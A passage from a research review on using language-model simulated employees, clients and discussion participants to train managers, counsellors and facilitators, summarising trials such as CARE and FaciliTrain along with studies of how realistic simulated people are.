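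These advantages depend on how the partner responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real employee accepts 30 per cent of blunt demands and 60 per cent of considerate ones, while an over-forgiving simulated employee accepts 90 and 95 per cent. After ten attempts at each, a manager might notice the difference with the real employee but probably not with the simulated one. Practising with the simulated employee would teach the manager that bluntness works, and repetition would strengthen the habit. This may be one reason feedback matters so much in these trials, since a coach can object to a bad message even when the partner accepts it.

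Simulating someone the user knows is also a problem because the model has only the user's description to go on. A few sentences about a father's forgotten medication would fit many different fathers. The model plays one of them, but the real father may have a fear of losing his independence that his child has never noticed. The user is then practising against their own idea of him. Researchers can't detect this by testing the user with another simulated partner, because that partner would be based on the same description. How closely simulated people resemble real ones matters just as much in training counsellors.

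Most of these systems also work in text, which gives people time to think and removes tone of voice, interruptions and silence. Kimani Cross and colleagues chose text partly because managers in noisy factories did not want to be overheard. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a spoken system that tens of thousands of managers have used. Its developers compared two designs. One replied three times as fast and let users interrupt, but the slower one kept the simulated employee in character better. Giving the conversation a more natural rhythm may therefore make the simulated employee less convincing.

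Finally, nothing is at stake in a practice conversation, which makes it safe to experiment but also removes much of what makes the real conversation hard. A manager who stays calm with a simulated employee does not have to face that employee at work the next morning. *Conversation Coach* reports that it has not shown that practice improves real conversations, and that too few managers in its comparison have used the tool so far to tell. The tool has many users, so an employer could give access to a randomly chosen half of its managers first, then ask employees how their last difficult conversation went, without telling them which managers had practised.

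## Training counsellors with simulated clients

Student counsellors often practise on one another, with one playing the client, before they meet real clients. *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training* (2025) proposes simulated clients as a further step. It cites research in which the first few people treated by clinicians newly trained in a therapy did worse than those treated later. The paper argues, but doesn't test, that practice with simulated clients might spare some real clients a beginner's mistakes.

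*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practising with simulated clients improves beginners' counselling skills. The researchers recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain with less than a year of counselling experience. They randomly assigned them to counsel simulated clients by text, with or without feedback from an AI, on a website called CARE.

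### A client who resists advice

A model given only a short description makes a poor client. Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026) explains that models tend to be too cooperative, and that a client who reveals every worry at once gives a beginner no chance to practise open questions. Experienced counsellors therefore wrote each client's background, based on difficult cases they had met, and rules for how the client should behave. Under these rules, clients should doubt encouragement, be reluctant to open up and show little insight into their own problems. GPT-4o plays the client, and the system checks each reply against the rules and replaces any that breaks one.

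The feedback comes from a smaller model, a version of Llama 2. A team that included some of the same researchers had trained it on therapy supervisors' comments on real support conversations. After a trainee sends a message, the model points out what the trainee did well or badly, explains why, and suggests an alternative. When one participant asked whether the client's parents had seen the client's efforts, the feedback suggested asking the client to say more about those efforts, a request that is harder to answer with a yes or no.

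The session took 75 minutes. After a short tutorial, everyone spent ten minutes with a simulated client, a man who was lonely after the holidays. They then practised for 20 minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again. This was the only stage with feedback, and only one group received it. Finally, everyone spent ten minutes with a young adult who had low self-esteem and a difficult family.

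### Scores before and after practice

Louie and colleagues scored the first and last conversations with classifiers, small language models trained to recognise particular skills. For each skill, the score is

score = messages showing the skill / all the trainee's messages

Three of the scores counted strong uses of empathy, open or well-aimed questions, and reflections, in which the counsellor repeats back something the client has expressed. The fourth counted poor suggestions, so a lower score was better. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points. The intervals are approximate and come from the published differences and test results.

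| Messages showing | Practice alone | Practice and feedback | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15 (6 to 24) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 (−2 to 7) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 (−4 to 12) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 (−7 to 7) |

The difference in empathy is large, at 0.72 standard deviations. In a conversation where someone sends ten messages, this means one or two more of them show strong empathy.

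The trial gives good evidence that feedback helped with empathy, but its effect on the other skills is uncertain. The paper also concludes that feedback improved reflections and questions, because these rose significantly in the feedback group (by 0.32 and 0.36 standard deviations) and not in the other. However, a significant rise in only one group does not show that the groups differ. Random assignment supports a direct comparison between the groups, and for reflections and questions that comparison is consistent with no effect.

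The classifiers made frequent errors. Louie and colleagues tuned and checked them against three experienced practitioners' labels for 370 messages from ten participants, along with some labels from older conversations. The classifiers' F1 scores were 0.74 for empathy, 0.78 for questions, 0.68 for poor suggestions and 0.56 for reflections. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with every missed or wrongly flagged message. Random errors like these mostly hide real differences.

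A more serious problem is that the classifiers and the feedback model were trained on the same expert comments, so, as in the Lend an Ear trial, trainees may partly have learned to write what the scoring system rewards. Those comments also favour one approach, in which the counsellor listens and lets the client find a solution. A participant who had worked with addiction objected to the feedback on the veteran, who had lost access to his children because of his drug use, because the AI kept recommending empathy when the participant would have called child protection services.

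### Why empathy fell without feedback

CARE's simulated clients met suggestions with scepticism, as instructed, and poor suggestions fell by almost the same amount in both groups. Louie and colleagues infer that trainees learned from the clients' reactions to stop giving bad advice. Clients who accepted suggestions too readily might instead have encouraged beginners to give advice. However, CARE's clients responded no differently to empathetic messages than to others, so trainees practising without feedback had no sign that empathy was worth the effort.

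The trainees without feedback still seem to have thought of counselling as solving problems. When asked what they had done well in the last conversation, 48 per cent mentioned their suggestions, compared with 14 per cent of those who had feedback. Some had rephrased the same solution several times to try to persuade the client. A client who resists advice can evidently discourage a bad suggestion without teaching trainees what to do instead.

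Empathy may also have fallen because of the last client, a young adult who was less forthcoming about feelings than the lonely man. This may have led trainees to ask for information instead of responding to emotion. Everyone met the clients in the same order, so the change in each group combines the effect of practice with the effect of a different client. If the last client alone lowered empathy scores by ten points, practice without feedback did no harm and practice with feedback raised empathy by 15 points. If the change of client made no difference, practice without feedback lowered empathy by nearly ten points and practice with feedback raised it by five. The trial can't distinguish between these cases because it had no group that skipped the practice, but in both, practice with feedback comes out 15 points better than practice without it.

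Practice without feedback also produced little skill in Lend an Ear and IMBUE, so CARE's result is probably not peculiar to its three clients. Only CARE provides evidence that practice without feedback is harmful.

It is less clear how the feedback worked. Trainees who had seen more examples of strong empathy in the suggested alternatives used more empathy afterwards, about two points more for each extra ten percentage points of such examples (p = 0.018). But the alternatives depended on what the trainee had written, so these trainees may have differed in other ways. Seeing good examples of questions and reflections did not predict improvement in those skills.

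Trainees' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Without feedback, their confidence in their listening skills rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, although those skills did not improve. With feedback, it rose by 0.13 points, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Relative to the other participants, those without feedback went from underrating their listening skills to slightly overrating them. Feedback can discourage people. One participant, who was told to improve six out of seven messages, felt that nothing would ever satisfy the AI.

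Researchers could test the explanation about clients' reactions using Katrina, a simulated client in a later version of CARE. She plays down her suicidal thoughts and is instructed to open up gradually if the therapist shows empathy and patience. Half of the trainees would practise with this client, and the other half with the same client without that instruction. If trainees learn from the client's reactions, the first half should keep up their empathy even without feedback.

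### Five weeks in a classroom

In Louie, Converse and colleagues' *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students on a graduate psychotherapy course could talk aloud to 30 simulated clients. A language model drafted the clients to match each week's reading, and a teaching assistant revised them. One client was in love with his therapist, and another had decided after a few sessions that therapy wasn't for him.

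For five weeks, the researchers varied what the 25 students did after each practice session. A conventional trial would have assigned each student to one of four activities for the whole period, leaving about six in each group. A micro-randomised trial assigns the same people again and again. Each time a student finished a session, the system picked one of the four activities at random, so the 171 sessions produced 171 assignments, with a median of seven per student. For each activity k, the researchers then estimated

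effect of k = average outcome after k − average outcome after the comparison activity

The averages cover all students and sessions, regardless of which activities the students had done before. Because each student tries several activities, differences between students, such as talent or enthusiasm, affect the comparison less than they would in a trial of 25 people where each person tried only one.

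Micro-randomised trials suit effects that appear at once, such as how useful a student finds an activity, but are much less suited to lasting ones. If feedback in the second week teaches a student to stop interrupting, for example, the student will still know this in the fourth week, when the system assigns no feedback. The lesson therefore improves sessions both with and without feedback. By the end of the course, nearly everyone has had some mixture of the activities, so there is no group without feedback to compare against. The trial therefore can't show whether five weeks of feedback make someone a better therapist.

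The activities varied in whether students received AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular replies they had given. Students rated the comparison activity, reflection on the whole session without feedback, 4.61 out of 7 for usefulness.

| Activity | Difference in rated usefulness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Particular replies, no feedback | −0.55 | −2.18 to 1.08 |
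| Whole session, with feedback | +0.05 | −0.91 to 1.02 |
| Particular replies, with feedback | +1.29 | 0.29 to 2.29 |

Only the last activity did clearly better. Students saw their own reply beside the AI's alternative, considered how the client might have reacted to the alternative, and then wrote a new version. They revised 15 of the 17 replies, blending the two versions in ten cases and copying the AI's in five. When students looked back at their replies without an alternative, they revised only five of the ten replies.

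These ratings are students' opinions of an exercise, collected after only 91 of the 171 sessions. If students who were bored by an activity tended to skip the rating, its average would look too high. A software fault also sometimes kept the questions from appearing in 48 per cent of the sessions assigned to whole-session reflection. Louie and colleagues left those sessions out of the main estimates. With them included, the advantage of the best activity was 1.00 point (0.32 to 1.67), so the fault doesn't explain the result. But students completed the whole-session reflection in only one of 48 sessions, so the comparison activity was close to doing nothing.

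The activity that students found most useful did not improve their measured skill. In the next session, the share of their messages containing strong questions fell by 12.9 percentage points (1 to 25). Louie and colleagues suggest that students were trying other approaches, including some that the course was teaching but the classifiers could not recognise. The drop could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared three activities on four skills, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one false positive nearly half the time.

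At the end of the course, 17 of the 25 students wished the simulated client could tell them how they had made it feel. CARE's first clients did not give this information, some of which a real client conveys through face and voice.

### Feedback and self-practice in group discussions

Feedback made no detectable difference in a small trial at MIT of *FaciliTrain* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for people who want to lead discussions between groups that disagree. Users listen to three simulated people talking and then respond aloud as the facilitator. The system teaches five techniques, such as inviting a quiet person to speak or connecting what two speakers have said. In the trial, six people received AI feedback on their responses and six reflected on their own. Everyone then led a simulated discussion about immigration.

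The group with feedback had an average F1 score of 0.63 for accurate use of the techniques, and the other group averaged 0.64. With six people in each group, a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of feedback runs from −0.14 to 0.12, so the trial can't rule out a considerable benefit or harm. The feedback group also started with more experience. Jiang and colleagues call the result inconclusive and warn against reading it as evidence that the two methods are equally good.

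Even if a larger trial found the same, it would not contradict CARE, because FaciliTrain's users had much more guidance than CARE's trainees had after their short tutorial. FaciliTrain's users studied a definition and examples of each technique before trying it, and those without feedback were told to reflect on what they had done. Definitions and examples may teach some of what feedback would, particularly when the skill is recognising when to use one of five techniques.

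Comfort with facilitation fell by 0.67 points among people who had feedback and rose by 0.33 among the others. But the feedback group had started much higher (4.33 compared with 3.00) and was still slightly more comfortable at the end. When the researchers showed participants both versions, nearly all preferred feedback, including those who had practised without it.

### How far a simulated client resembles a real one

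At least 88 of CARE's 94 participants rated each client as authentic, but beginners have met few real clients to compare them with. The participant with experience of addiction was less convinced, and said that real people often lie. After a few questions, they call a suggestion a good idea and promise to follow it just to end the subject, whereas the simulated client kept politely refusing. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes this as a common gap. Psychiatrists have long studied patients who conceal or exaggerate their symptoms, but developers usually make simulated patients truthful, so trainees who work only with truthful clients don't practise noticing when a client makes a promise they don't mean to keep.

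A simulated client's resistance also needs to change in response to the counsellor. According to *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), most simulators don't do this, which is consistent with the explanation for falling empathy in CARE. In *PatientAct* (2026), raters scored the simulated client's resistance as more authentic than that of the best earlier system, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale. But when the developers used a language model as a judge, it ranked an older system higher on two of the five measures. Developers who rely on such judges may therefore choose the wrong simulated client.

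Even convincing simulated clients can be too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Two real people can get the same depression score from different symptoms, such as sleeplessness in one and guilt in the other. The simulated patients varied less and answered more like an average patient. Larger models, reasoning and more detailed prompts reduced the problem but did not remove it. A trainee might practise with many such clients and still be unprepared for an unusual one.

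Part of the sameness may come from the underlying model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) gave 43 personas to agents on a simulated social network and rotated which of five models played each one. They then trained a classifier to identify the persona and the model from the wording of a post. It identified the persona 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent by chance, and the model 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent.

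The persona clearly affected the wording, since 32.6 per cent is 14 times the chance rate. The two figures are hard to compare directly, because choosing among 43 personas is harder than choosing among five models. Roytburg and Ippolito avoided this problem in another test, in which they averaged the wording of each combination of model and persona and found which other combination was most similar. In 92 per cent of cases, this was the same model playing a different persona, rather than a different model playing the same persona.

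These personas came from AI accounts on a real social network, and the prompt described each with a short biography and up to five old posts. A detailed client written by a therapist may be more distinctive, and two clients who use similar phrases can still want different things. But if a course runs 30 clients on one model, they may all talk about their problems in the same way. Eight of FaciliTrain's 12 participants complained that the simulated speakers sounded alike, and one said that they talked like ChatGPT. Running the clients on several models would be an easy way to vary how they talk, though nobody seems to have tested whether it improves training.

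Changing one trait of a simulated person can also change others. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described a user as either fond of risk or cautious, and asked which of two phone cases the user would choose, a vivid orange one or a dull grey one. They measured how far the choice depended on the attitude to risk:

shift = | p(orange, given fond of risk) − p(orange, given cautious) |

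If the model chose orange 70 per cent of the time for the risk-taker and 50 per cent for the cautious user, the shift would be 0.20, and Ren and colleagues counted any shift above 0.15. Some shift is natural when the prompt leaves the user's taste open, because risk-takers may be more likely to like bright colours. When the prompt stated a definite preference, the choice shifted in at most 3.6 per cent of 477 test scenarios. When it stated that the user had no preference, the choice still shifted in 38 to 76 per cent of them, depending on the model, even though the models could correctly report that the user had no preference.

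Suppose a teacher wants to know how students cope with anger and writes calm and angry versions of the same client. The angry version may also be less articulate or more suspicious of therapy, even though the teacher changed only one word. If students do worse with it, the teacher can't be sure anger is the reason. It would help to specify the traits that matter instead of leaving them open or calling them neutral, and to compare transcripts of the two versions instead of asking the model to describe the client. But specifying more traits can weaken the one the teacher wants to vary. In one of the models Ren and colleagues tested, stating a preference such as one for muted colours reduced the effect of the intended trait to 82 per cent of its usual size. They studied simple choices by simulated consumers, so the size of the problem in a counselling conversation is unknown.

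### No measurements on real clients

CARE, the classroom trial and FaciliTrain measured skill with simulated people, not whether real clients got better. Their skill scores are therefore at the first level of the four-level scale, behaviour inside the simulation. The Rehearsal trial ranks higher because participants argued live with a human, although that person was a researcher playing a part. Jiang and colleagues nonetheless cite the trial as showing transfer to real-world outcomes.

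Much other research on simulated patients doesn't measure skill. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* cites reviews finding that many studies assess whether such systems are usable, satisfying or realistic. For example, *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026) compared two formats, typed conversations and talking avatars, by asking psychology students how valuable they found each. The students saw both as a supplement to human teaching and supervision.

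When a study scores skill on a simulated client, any fault in the client affects the score. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a patient simulator as part of the measuring instrument, because its answers determine what an interviewer can find out and how hard that is. If the simulated client doesn't respond to empathy, a trainee who has learned to use it will get no further than one who hasn't, even though a real client might confide in the first trainee and not come back to the second.

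Testing the effect on real clients would be slow but feasible. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* describes a randomised trial that followed medical students for a year, and Stanford HAI reports that Louie and colleagues are adapting CARE for community mental health centres that train their own counsellors. A centre could give CARE to a randomly chosen half of its new counsellors first, then compare how the two halves' first clients fare, using the symptom questionnaires that clients fill in and the number who drop out. Clients of the same counsellor tend to have somewhat similar results, so the trial would need more people than a simple comparison. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, the number of clients in each half is roughly

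n ≈ (16 / d²) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of clients per counsellor and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between counsellors. If d were 0.2, m were 10 and ρ were 0.05 (all invented figures), each half would need about 580 clients and 58 counsellors. That is more than most centres train in a year, so several would have to take part.
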